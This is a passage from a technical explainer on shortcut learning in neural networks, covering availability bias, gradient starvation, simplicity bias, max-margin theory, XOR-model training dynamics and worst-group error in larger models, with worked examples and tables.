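Hermann and colleagues trained their networks on 3,200 examples, split equally between the classes, and averaged the results over 10 runs. The core feature's accuracy stayed fixed at 90%. Their standard network had eight layers of 128 units and used ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, they could prefer a spurious feature even when it was less predictive than the core feature. The pattern was similar when the correlation between the features was instead 0.4 or 0.8.

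They then fixed the amplification ratio at 64 and the spurious feature's agreement with the label at 85%, and varied the network's depth and width. The bias grew with depth. This is the only trend they report, so the experiment doesn't show that every way of adding capacity has the same effect.

The best classifier for these data is a weighted sum of two numbers, so the deeper networks did not need their extra capacity. A ReLU network can compute such a sum, so the bias cannot come from an inability to express the right rule. It cannot come from memorising incidental details either, because the inputs contain only the two features. However, the standard training run lasted 100 passes through the data at every depth, so some of the bias may reflect what a deep network learns in that time rather than what it would eventually learn.

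To isolate the effect of nonlinearity, the researchers compared two-layer networks that differed only in their hidden units' activation function. The networks had the same starting weights and the same training data, in which the two features were equally predictive and the amplification ratio was 32. The ReLU and tanh networks were both more biased than the linear network. In a further comparison across many levels of agreement and amplification, linear networks were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias.

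Adding layers to a linear network does not let it express more functions. Its decision boundary for these data is a straight line at any depth. The dense middle of the data determines where that line lies everywhere, including in regions with few examples. A nonlinear network can bend its boundary in those regions.

The difference between the training data and the test grid probably accounts for part of the measured bias. At 85% agreement, the two features conflict in about 15% of the training examples, and most of these conflicts are mild, with at least one feature close to zero. On the test grid they conflict half the time, and the corners contain extreme conflicts that the training data almost never include. The training data provide little evidence about the right answer there, so the result depends heavily on how the network extrapolates. The grid is therefore a poor measure of average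 accuracy on data like the training set, but a reasonable test of what happens when feature and label disagree.

Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. The two features had the same amplitude and both passed through a nonlinear function, but the core feature also passed through extra random layers. The networks were biased towards the spurious feature, which was less deeply embedded. Although this result averages only three runs, it suggests that a feature can become a shortcut because the alternative takes more steps to decode, as well as because of differences in amplitude.

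### Does a larger object win?

In pictures, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. Wolff and Wolff (2022) found that when a picture contained two objects with opposing labels, networks tended to classify it by the larger one. Hermann and colleagues applied this idea to their synthetic data by drawing a circle and a square at random, non-overlapping positions in each picture. The spurious feature set the colour of the circle, and the core feature set the colour of the square. The area of each shape, its pixel footprint, took the place of amplification.

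They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on these pictures. When the two colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew as they enlarged the circle from one to five times the square's area. At four times the area, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's. Both shapes were small. The square covered about 400 of the picture's 50,176 pixels, and the largest circle about 2,000. In a photograph, the background usually covers far more of the picture than the object in front of it.

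The researchers tested this explanation on Waterbirds, where their networks had relied too much on the background, by altering the pictures in several ways:

| Change to the picture | Effect on the background |
|---|---|
| Enlarge the bird | covers fewer pixels |
| Remove squares of background around the bird | covers fewer pixels |
| Convert the background to greyscale | loses its colour |
| Blur the background | loses its fine detail |
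| Add noise to the background | becomes harder to read |

When the bird and background indicated different labels, networks classified more pictures by the bird if it was larger, if parts of the background were missing, or if the background had no colour. Blurring the background or adding noise to it also shifted reliance towards the bird. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only its final layer trained on the birds, was also sensitive to these changes, although pretraining helped.

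Enlarging the bird makes the core feature easier to see and also shrinks the background. Removing background squares is a cleaner test because the bird stays the same. But a background with missing squares or no colour may also be harder to identify as land or water, which would make it weaker evidence as well as less available. Scale and evidence are fully separate only in the synthetic data, where amplification doesn't change the best classifier.

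### What does the theory of wide networks predict?

Hermann and colleagues also analysed the effect mathematically using the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks as a form of kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input from the training labels, based on how similar the input is to each training example. The kernel k(x, x′) measures this similarity. For a neural network, it is how much a small training step on x′ changes the output for x. In a very wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training, so the kernel and the data are enough to work out what the network will learn.

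For a linear network, the kernel is the ordinary dot product of the two inputs. For a two-layer ReLU network, it also depends on the angle between them in a nonlinear way:

k(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ h(u)

where u is the cosine of the angle and

h(u) = [u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] / π

If both features of an example equal 1 and the spurious feature is amplified by 4, the input is (4, 1). Flipping the sign of the core feature gives (4, −1), and flipping the sign of the spurious feature instead gives (−4, 1). The ReLU kernel between (4, 1) and (4, −1) is about 15, but between (4, 1) and (−4, 1) it is about 0.2. Training on (4, 1) therefore changes the output for (4, −1) far more than the output for (−4, 1). The network initially treats examples as similar when their spurious features match, even if their core features point to opposite labels.

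The theorems concern sensitivity, which measures how much the prediction function changes when the researchers rescale one feature slightly, ignoring changes in the function's overall size. To determine which of the two features has the greater effect, they take successive derivatives until they find one in which the features differ.

Call the amplifications a₁ and a₂ and the class means μ₁ and μ₂. In a linear network, the sensitivities to the two features are equal for every amplification and at every order of derivative, so by this measure there is no availability bias. In a ReLU network, the direction of the bias is the sign of

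(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂)

A positive sign means the network is more sensitive to the more available feature, and a negative sign means it is more sensitive to the less available one. If the features are equally predictive, μ₁ equals μ₂ and the sign is positive whenever the amplifications differ. If the more available feature is less predictive, the network is more sensitive to it only when that feature's amplification is large enough to compensate.

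Let feature 1 be a spurious feature with 85% agreement and feature 2 a core feature that is right 90% of the time, with a₂ = 1. Then μ₁² is about 1.07 and μ₂² about 1.64. At a₁ = 1.2, the first bracket is 1.44 × 1.07 − 1.64, or about −0.10, and the second is 0.2. The product is negative, so the network is more sensitive to the core feature. At a₁ = 1.3, the first bracket is about +0.17 and the sign has flipped. The change comes where a₁/a₂ equals μ₂/μ₁, which is about 1.24. The same calculation for other levels of agreement gives:

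| Agreement of the spurious feature | Its class mean μ₁ | Amplification ratio at which the sign flips |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 5.1 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| 85% | 1.04 | 1.24 |

According to the formula, a spurious feature that is right 60% of the time can outweigh a core feature that is right 90% of the time if the spurious feature is amplified a little more than five times as much.

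### How well does the theory fit the experiments?

The theory and the experiments agree on the main point, that availability can override agreement in a ReLU network. The theory is less reliable for estimating the size of this effect. The sensitivities to the two features are identical in the first eight derivatives and differ only in the ninth, so the formula shows which sensitivity is larger, but the difference may be very small. Sensitivity is also a different quantity from the shortcut bias measured in the experiments, so the ratios in the table are not the points at which a network starts to follow the less predictive feature in most cases where the two features conflict.

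The proof covers only very wide networks with two layers, so it doesn't explain why bias grew with depth. It also replaces h(u) with a simpler quadratic function, (815/3072)(1 + u)², which is about 6% too high for inputs that point in the same direction and about 17% too low for inputs at right angles. Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern with both functions in a simulation with 50 training examples per class, so the substitution seems harmless.

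The assumption of small covariance is more troublesome because it places the examples in each class almost exactly at their class mean. In the synthetic experiments, the standard deviation was 1 and the class means were close to 1, so the classes overlapped. In the simulation that checked the theory, the standard deviation was 0.01, and even the weaker feature had a class mean of 0.1, ten standard deviations from zero, so both features predicted the label almost perfectly. In that limit, μ measures how far apart the classes are, not how often a feature predicts the label correctly. This makes μ another kind of scale, and the formula compares the two features by the product aμ. Reading the result as a trade-off between agreement and availability therefore relies on a link between μ and agreement that comes from data with much more scatter.

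The assumption also affects the result for linear networks. Rescaling a feature multiplies the linear prediction function by a constant. This doesn't affect the sensitivity measure, so it would show no bias however the network weighted the two features. Amplification still changes the function's weights on the original features, which are a₁²μ₁ and a₂²μ₂. Doubling the amplification of one of two equally predictive features therefore makes it count four times as much as the other.

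The linear networks in the experiments probably avoided this because their classes had realistic scatter. With scatter, the weights that minimise squared error are those of the best classifier, whatever the amplification. A linear network that trains for long enough will reach them. Linear networks are therefore unbiased in both the theorem and the experiments, but for different reasons.

Lim and colleagues call the small-covariance assumption "somewhat risky" because the clusters in real data are widely scattered. They also find that linear networks give more weight to larger clusters, while Hermann and colleagues found linear networks nearly unbiased. These results are compatible because Hermann and colleagues varied the scale of a feature, not the sizes of the clusters, in data where a straight line was the best boundary. A linear model can be insensitive to a feature's scale and still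 give more weight to larger clusters.

### Can availability be measured in real data?

In real pictures nobody sets the amplification, so Lim and colleagues proposed a way to estimate availability from a network's own kernel. Take a set of pictures, let K be the table of kernel values for every pair, and let g be a list of labels, +1 or −1, for the pictures. The availability of that labelling is

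availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

The score is high when pictures with the same label are similar under the kernel and pictures with different labels are not. The list g can hold either the true labels or the labels a shortcut would give, so the score can compare the two labellings on the same pictures. A high score also means the network can fit the labelling quickly.

They first checked the measure on handwritten digits, with a small patch in one corner as the spurious feature. As they enlarged the patch from a single pixel to a 7 × 7 square, its availability rose in a two-layer ReLU network. This matches the result for the circle and square, although even the largest patch covered only about 6% of the image.

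The researchers calculated the scores for a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, using 500 random training pictures. In both datasets, the shortcut labelling had higher availability than the true labels, even though it was less predictive. But they had chosen the shortcut labels to match the network's predictions on the test set, so the comparison is new evidence only of the labels' higher availability, not of the network's preference for them. The measure can also miss shortcuts when a stronger one dominates the labels, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a feature is safe.

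## Why does gradient training pick up the shortcut first?

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A shortcut that is easier to extract than the core feature lowers the loss sooner, so the network learns it first. The shortcut then weakens the training signal for the core feature.

### How does the shortcut use up the training signal?

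Classifiers are usually trained to minimise the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. With this loss, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. An example whose correct label gets a probability of 99% therefore pulls one-fiftieth as hard as one whose correct label gets 50%.

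Suppose a sample of 100 Waterbirds pictures has 95 in which the background agrees with the label and 5 in which it conflicts. At the start of training, the network gives both labels a probability of about 0.5 on every picture, so each picture exerts a pull of 0.5. All 100 pictures pull toward using the bird, for a total of 50. The 95 agreeing pictures pull toward using the background and the 5 conflicting ones pull against it, for a net pull of 45. Because the two totals are similar, the network learns the feature that is easier to extract faster.

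Now suppose the network has learned only the background and is 95% confident in the label it indicates, which matches how often that label is correct. Each agreeing picture has a pull of 0.05 and each conflicting picture a pull of 0.95, so each group's pull totals 4.75. The two totals cancel for the background, so its weights stop growing. They add up to 9.5 for the bird, less than a fifth of the original 50.

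| Agreement | Training signal left for the core feature |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% of the original |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |

Half of what remains comes from the conflicting examples. If the network memorises them, that half disappears too.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. In their simplified setting, one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some, and the frequent feature slows the learning of the rare one.

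In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in very wide networks when two features of unequal strength are present in the same examples. If the two features appeared in separate examples, the network would learn them independently.

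They demonstrated the effect with points on a plane and a two-layer network of 500 hidden units. In one version, no straight line could separate the two classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a vertical line could just separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curve. A penalty on the size of the network's outputs did restore it, because it stops the stronger feature from growing so much and leaving too little training signal for the weaker one.

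### Do networks learn the harder feature as well?

In some experiments, networks never learned the harder feature, so starvation can be more than a delay. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify with it. A linear feature needs one piece, because each class lies on its own side. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in bands, so five bands need four pieces.

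Their synthetic examples had one linear feature and many five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. After training, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples so it no longer carried information about the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the others had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the harder five-band features, since they reached 100% accuracy once the researchers removed the linear one.

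The result was the same with pictures that had a handwritten digit above a vehicle. One class paired the digit 0 with automobiles, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Four image-recognition networks, including ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit. Shuffling the vehicles among the pictures did not change the networks' accuracy, although one of the four, GoogLeNet, could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy.

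Shah and colleagues then made the linear feature uninformative in 10% of examples, so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, while seven-band features still predicted it perfectly. Networks of six sizes reached 94% to 95% accuracy on new examples, about the most that the linear feature allows. Their accuracy again fell to chance when that feature was shuffled. Their training accuracy was 98% or higher, so they had also fitted many examples that the linear feature could not classify. They must have memorised most of these, since the extra accuracy did not carry over to new examples.

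These networks ignored a core feature that predicted the label perfectly and relied on a worse one, which the data could not justify. But the band features are hard by design and far more complex than a straight line. Hermann and Lampinen's networks did use a hard feature when the easy one agreed with the label rarely enough. It is also unclear how far the result extends to photographs, because the field has lacked a general definition of a feature, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They provide a definition for networks with a single hidden layer and establish simplicity bias in those networks.

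### What is the max-margin solution?

In photographs, the core feature is often no more complicated than the shortcut, and in theory a weighted sum of the inputs could be enough to use either. To explain why a model can still come to rely on the shortcut, we need to know which classifier the training eventually reaches.

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results, and predicts the label from the sign of the total. The margin of an example is this total multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), so it is positive when the prediction is right. Doubling every weight doubles every margin without changing any prediction. To fix the scale, researchers require a margin of at least 1 on every training example and choose the weights with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. These weights are the max-margin solution. The distance from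 the decision boundary to the nearest training example is 1 divided by the norm, so the smallest norm gives the largest distance.

When a linear classifier can label every training example correctly, gradient descent on the log loss gradually turns the weights towards the solution with the largest margin, even without an explicit term favouring large margins.

Suppose there are two features, and count each as positive when it points to the right label. The core feature is always positive, so it can classify everything alone. The spurious feature is +1 in agreeing examples and −1 in conflicting ones. Among the agreeing training examples, the least clear has a core value of 0.5. Among the conflicting ones, the least clear has a core value of 2. With weights c and s for the core and spurious features, the requirements are

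0.5c + s ≥ 1 (least clear agreeing example)

2c − s ≥ 1 (least clear conflicting example)

A classifier that ignores the spurious feature has s = 0 and needs c = 2, so its norm is 2 and its gap is 0.5. The smallest norm comes from c = 0.8 and s = 0.6, which meet both requirements exactly. That norm is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, so the gap is 1, twice as large as without the spurious feature.

Both classifiers label every training example correctly. But for a new conflicting example with a core value of 0.5, the max-margin classifier's total is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it predicts the wrong label. It mislabels every conflicting example with a core value below 0.75, while the other classifier labels them all correctly.

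If the training set had contained one conflicting example with a core value of 0.5, the second requirement would be 0.5c − s ≥ 1. The max-margin solution would then be c = 2 and s = 0, so the model would not rely on the shortcut.

### Why do conflicting examples look easier to separate?

In this example, the conflicting pictures were clearer only because there were few of them, and a small sample is less likely to include hard cases. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the resulting imbalance a geometric skew.

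They studied tasks that should be easy, in which the core feature always determines the label and the spurious feature takes only two values. In the simplest case the core feature also has two values, so all the data lie at four points, one for each group. There the max-margin solution ignores the spurious feature whenever agreement is below 100%. High agreement alone therefore does not produce reliance in the long run. The core feature also has to vary among examples with the same label.

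Max-margin classifiers trained on core features from the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 had larger norms when they were trained on more examples. Classifying only the few examples where the spurious feature conflicts with the label therefore takes a much smaller norm than classifying the whole set by the core feature. A model can keep its norm smaller by using the spurious feature for the majority, where it agrees with the label, and putting a small weight on the core feature for the rest.

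Let r be the norm needed for the conflicting examples alone, divided by the norm needed for all of them, using only core features in both cases. For a spurious feature with values of ±1, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that its weight s satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ s ≤ 1/r − 1

In the example above, r is 0.5/2 = 0.25, and the limits are 0 and 3, too wide to be informative. The weight must be at least 0.8 when r is 0.01 and close to zero when r is close to 1. As agreement approaches 100%, there are fewer conflicting examples and r shrinks. Consistent with this, a max-margin classifier's accuracy on digits with a reversed spurious feature fell steadily as training agreement rose from 50% to 100%.

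### Can a linear model rely on a shortcut when the core feature is perfect?

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* heavy reliance on the spurious feature even when the core feature was equally clear in every example. Each example was a list of 300 numbers. The first was the spurious feature, which was ±10 and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The second was the label itself, +1 or −1. The other 298 were random noise.

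A linear model trained on 1,000 examples labelled all of them correctly, and its training loss fell to about one billionth. On test data in which agreement was only 10%, its accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 passes through the training data. It was right on about 90% of agreeing test examples and about 30% of conflicting ones. A model that copied the second number would have made no errors.

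The explanation is again that the shortcut allows a smaller norm:

1. A margin of 1 requires a weight of 1 on the core feature but only 0.1 on the spurious feature, because its values are ten times as large.
2. The spurious feature gets the conflicting examples wrong, so the model has to correct them in some other way.
3. Each example has its own pattern of noise. Weights that match the patterns of the conflicting examples raise those examples' margins in proportion to the number of noise inputs. They disturb the other margins only in proportion to its square root.
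4. With enough noise inputs and few enough conflicting examples, the combination of shortcut and noise has a smaller norm than any classifier that relies mainly on the core feature.

The model uses noise in the training data to correctly classify examples whose labels conflict with the shortcut. New examples have different noise, so this correction fails and the model's predictions follow the shortcut. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so this mechanism doesn't require the huge surplus of weights that many accounts of shortcut learning assume.

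Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to a preference for large margins and propose losses that favour equal margins. In their data, a linear classifier with the same margin on every training example must use only the core feature. Lim and colleagues argue that controlling margins is not enough. They show that as the penalty on large outputs increases, a linear network's boundary approaches the one squared error would produce, which can still favour the shortcut.

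The results disagree because the data differ. In Puli and colleagues' data, the core feature has the same strength in every example, so a linear classifier can use it to give every example the same margin. The clusters that Lim and colleagues study are scattered, so exactly equal margins are impossible and the best compromise depends on how many examples each cluster contains. Photographs are more like the scattered clusters, although Puli and colleagues report that their loss functions reduced shortcut learning on several vision and language tasks.

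In the simplicity-bias experiments, maximizing the margin also seems to discourage relying on the shortcut alone. A classifier that combined the linear feature with all the band features would have had a much larger margin than the networks did. But it would have needed a complicated boundary, and training had nearly eliminated the loss before the networks learned one. Training reaches the max-margin solution only in the limit, so it can stop far from that solution.

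### How long does the shortcut's weight last?

Even when the max-margin solution ignores the spurious feature, training may take impractically long to reach that solution. Nagarajan and colleagues call this second source of reliance a statistical skew, and it occurs in the four-point data even though they have no geometric skew.

Suppose the loss on an example is e^(−margin), which behaves much like the log loss when margins are large, and both features have values of ±1. All weights start at zero. The early updates push the spurious weight up in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is agreement. It stops growing when the agreeing and conflicting examples balance, at

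s = ½ ln[p / (1 − p)]

This is half the logarithm of the odds of agreement, or 0.69 at 80% agreement, 1.47 at 95% and 2.30 at 99%. The core weight c keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time. At 95% agreement, c is about 6.1 after 1,000 units of time (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps) and about 13.0 after a million. Training a thousand times as long therefore only about halves the network's relative reliance on the spurious feature, s/c, from 0.24 to 0.11.

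This does no harm on the four points, because predictions are correct once c exceeds s. It becomes a problem if the spurious feature is stronger at test time or the core feature is weaker. At a ratio of 0.24, the prediction reverses if a conflicting spurious feature is a little over four times its usual size.

To test whether this happens in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of a set of pictures, one where the spurious feature agreed with the label and one where it conflicted. They repeated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Repeating pictures adds no new data points, so the max-margin solution stays the same. But networks trained on the repeated set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, on both digits and CIFAR-10.

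The two skews help separate the effects of the share and the number of conflicting examples. The share sets the statistical skew, regardless of training set size. The number affects the geometric skew, because a larger sample of these examples contains more hard cases.

### Shortcuts as the fastest-learned patterns

The neural tangent kernel measures how much training on one input changes a network's output for another. Each eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs over all the inputs that a wide network learns independently of other patterns. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, and with squared error the remaining error in that pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−eigenvalue × time), so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

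Lim and colleagues argue that shortcuts are the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. For a linear network and clusters whose centres lie at right angles, the eigenvalue for the direction of one cluster is

eigenvalue = V + πm²

π is a cluster's share of the examples, m is its distance from the origin and V is the variance within clusters. Higher agreement raises π for the agreeing clusters and lowers it for the conflicting ones. With m = 1 and V = 0.1, the agreeing direction is learned 2.5 times as fast as the conflicting one at 80% agreement, 4.6 times as fast at 95% and 5.7 times as fast at 99%. The ratio rises mostly because the conflicting direction is learned more slowly.

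A head start does not by itself determine how much influence a direction has at the end of training. The final weight is πm divided by the eigenvalue, so the two can be compared. At 95% agreement:

| Variance within clusters (V) | Learning speed, agreeing ÷ conflicting | Final weight, agreeing ÷ conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 19 | 1 |

The two ratios always multiply to 19, the odds of agreement, so a bigger lead in learning speed goes with a smaller difference in final weight. At least in linear networks with squared error, then, learning a feature quickly doesn't reliably mean that the network will keep relying on it.

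The researchers also mapped which pixels affect each pattern in a two-layer nonlinear network. In Waterbirds, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues depended mainly on the background. In CelebA, they depended more on the edges of the face or the background than on the hair. These maps suggest that the link between shortcuts and large eigenvalues extends beyond the linear case, but they do not measure how agreement changes learning speed.

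### A network that follows training from start to finish

Analyses based on a fixed kernel cannot show how a network builds new features as it trains. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer ReLU network without fixing the kernel. Each input is a string of d digits, each +1 or −1. The label follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule, so it is +1 when the first two digits differ and −1 when they match. Neither digit alone gives any information about the label, so no weighted sum of the two can compute it. The third digit is the spurious feature, which agrees with the label with probability 1 − λ. The remaining digits are random.

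The network trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a batch of examples at each step. Each batch contains only new examples, so the network cannot memorise them. Any reliance on the shortcut must therefore come from the order and speed of learning.

Each hidden unit has weights on the input digits and one output weight. The analysis divides training into three phases:

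1. In a very short first phase, every unit's weight on the spurious digit takes the same sign as its output weight, so that all the units push the prediction towards the spurious feature.
2. In the second phase, the spurious weights grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to agreement minus 50%. By the end, the network's answer matches the spurious digit on almost every input.
3. In the third phase, which takes up most of training, the agreeing examples have large margins and contribute little gradient. The spurious weights grow more slowly, and growth of the XOR weights is exponentially suppressed.

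The shortcut leads from the start because any unit can use the third digit on its own. A unit makes progress on XOR only through inputs where the first two digits determine whether it is active, which is about one input in √d with random starting weights. In the second phase, both sets of weights grow by a roughly constant factor per step, but the shortcut's initial push is about √d times as large, ignoring logarithmic factors, or ten times as large for strings of 100 digits.

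By comparison, learning XOR alone takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The main theorem shows that with the shortcut present, after that many examples, accuracy approaches 100% on agreeing inputs and 0% on conflicting ones as d grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar also prove this result for weights that start at a smaller scale, where the network sees far more examples and still fails to learn XOR.

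The theorem applies only when λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, so conflicting examples must become rarer as the inputs get longer. It also describes the network at only one point in training and doesn't rule out recovery later.

### When does the core feature catch up?

If the share of conflicting examples stays constant, the network can still learn the core feature later in training. In simulations with 100 digits and ten hidden units, the spurious weights grew, overshot and then shrank when λ was large enough. Several units began to learn XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly.

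LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate the delay with an idealised model of one hidden unit. The spurious feature first settles where the network's confidence in it equals its agreement, as in the Waterbirds calculation. From there, the XOR weights grow exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) × ln[(1 − λ) / λ]

The first part is the training signal that the shortcut leaves behind. The second is the square of the unit's output weight, which grew along with the shortcut. If the XOR weights have a size of 0.01 when the spurious feature settles, the time until they overtake the spurious weight is:

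| Agreement | Growth rate of the core feature | Time to overtake |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.44 | 11 |
| 95% | 0.28 | 18 |
| 99% | 0.091 | 59 |
| 99.9% | 0.014 | 404 |

Times are the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and only comparisons between rows are meaningful. Going from 80% to 95% agreement increases the time needed to learn the core feature by less than a factor of two, but going from 99% to 99.9% increases it almost sevenfold. With a fixed training time, a network could therefore learn the core feature at moderate agreement but not at very high agreement. This is one possible reason why much of the increase in reliance in experiments occurs at very high agreement.

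The core feature also emerges more slowly when the spurious feature is easier, as Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found in *Complexity Matters*. They built data from pairs of rules on binary digits, a core rule that always gives the label and a simpler rule that correlates with it. Some rules were parities, the product of all the relevant digits. Others were staircases, which add up products of one digit, two digits, three digits and so on, each product extending the one before by a digit.

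They also found that the network retains the spurious feature after learning the core feature, and that separate groups of units encode the two. The XOR simulations show the same separation. A network can therefore stop making errors on conflicting examples and still contain the shortcut. This supports methods that retrain only the final layer, since the units for the core feature are already there and only need more weight.

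Batch size may affect which group of units becomes dominant. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that networks trained on coloured digits learned colour quickly and shape later. Smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, while random noise in the pictures increased it. Their theory predicts that gradient descent on the full training set favours the shortcut in the long run and that small batches favour the core feature.

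The XOR theorem seems compatible with this, even though SGD favours the shortcut in that setting. Its batches are very large, with 5,000 examples in the simulations, so each step is close to the exact gradient. Li and colleagues also assume that separate groups of units for the two features already exist, whereas the XOR analysis explains how the shortcut dominates before those groups form.

### Are linear models biased towards shortcuts or not?

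Several of these results find shortcuts in linear models, while Hermann and colleagues found linear networks nearly unbiased towards available features. The findings concern different data, and training leads to a different solution in each case:

| Data | What a linear model approaches | Does it favour the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes, two noisy features | the best linear classifier | no |
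| Four points, core feature always right | the max-margin solution, very slowly | only until training has run long enough |
| Core feature always right, few hard conflicting examples or many noise inputs | the max-margin solution | yes |
| Scattered clusters of unequal size | the least-squares fit | yes, if agreeing clusters are larger |

The first row describes Hermann and colleagues' experiments. The classes overlapped, so no straight line could separate them, and training had no max-margin solution to approach.

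Once the classes are separable, a feature's scale affects even a linear model. In the two-feature example above, the spurious feature had values of ±1 and contributed 0.6 to the total. If its values are ±0.1 instead, it carries the same information, but the model needs a larger weight, and so a larger norm, to use it as much. The max-margin solution becomes c = 1.92 and s = 0.38, and the spurious feature contributes only 0.04.

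The studies also define bias differently. Hermann and colleagues measured it against the best classifier for the same data and, in their theorem, by sensitivity to a feature's scale. Puli and colleagues tested whether the shortcut contributes more than the core feature to the total. Lim and colleagues measured the weight on each cluster's direction in the best least-squares fit, so their networks can favour the shortcut and still minimise the loss.

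## Why can a larger model do worse on the conflicting cases?

A larger model usually makes fewer errors on average, but its worst-group error can rise. Sagawa and colleagues found this in 2020 with models trained by reweighting, which gives every group the same total weight in the loss. Such a model cannot reach a low training loss while getting the rare groups wrong, so the result needs an explanation.

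For CelebA, the researchers trained ResNet-10 networks, a smaller version of ResNet-50, and varied the width from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training portraits and 25.6% on the test portraits. As width increased, training error fell to zero, but worst-group test error rose to more than 60%.

For Waterbirds, they ran the pictures through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 and computed random weighted sums of its output, replacing negative results with zero. They trained linear classifiers on between 1 and 10,000 of these random features. The best classifier used only 90 features and had a worst-group error of 17.7% in training and 26.6% at test. Among the classifiers large enough to fit every training picture, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%.

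On both datasets, average test error fell as model size increased. The small models did well on the rare groups because of reweighting, since worst-group error was high at every size without it.

A large model can represent any rule that a small one can. It could use the small model's rule and memorise the training examples that rule misclassifies. This would give it no training errors and roughly the small model's test error, but training produced a different solution.

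### Why does the ability to memorise matter?

A small model has to apply much the same rule to every example. Under reweighting, the two conflicting groups carry half the total weight, so a rule that follows the spurious feature has a weighted error of about 50%. A rule that follows the core feature has a lower error if it is right more than half the time. Reweighting therefore pushes a small model towards the core feature.

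A large model can get every training example right with either rule by memorising the examples that the rule gets wrong. The training loss then no longer distinguishes the two rules, so which one the model learns depends on which of the many error-free solutions the training method tends to find. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training tends to find the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples.

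They tested this idea on simulated data, with 3,000 training examples and 90% agreement. Each input had 100 core numbers and 100 spurious numbers. The core numbers were scattered around the label (+1 or −1) with a variance of 100. The spurious numbers were scattered around the label that the spurious feature indicated, with a variance of only 1. The model was again a linear classifier on random features, trained with reweighting.

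The results resembled those on real pictures. The best worst-group test error was 28.5%, from a small model, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. The large models did very well on agreeing test examples and badly on conflicting ones, although they had fitted every conflicting example in training. The researchers then centred the spurious numbers on zero, so that they no longer carried any information. Without this shortcut, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

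### How many examples does each rule leave to memorise?

In the simulation, a single core number is a weak predictor of the label because its noise has a standard deviation of 10. Averaging all 100 core numbers reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 1, so the average has the wrong sign whenever the noise exceeds one standard deviation in the wrong direction, which happens 15.9% of the time. The average of the spurious numbers has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign almost always matches the spurious feature.

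| Rule | Errors among 2,700 agreeing examples | Errors among 300 conflicting examples | Total to memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the spurious feature | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Follow the core feature | 428 | 48 | 476 |

A model that uses the core rule still has to memorise about 476 examples at any level of agreement, while one that uses the spurious rule has to memorise all the conflicting examples. The two totals are equal when 15.9% of the examples conflict. A large model should therefore rely on the spurious rule when agreement is above about 84%, because it then leaves fewer examples to memorise, and on the core rule when agreement is lower.

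Sagawa and colleagues do not make this calculation. It simplifies by assuming that the model follows one rule throughout and that every example is equally hard to memorise, but it can still be compared with two experiments in which they varied the training data.

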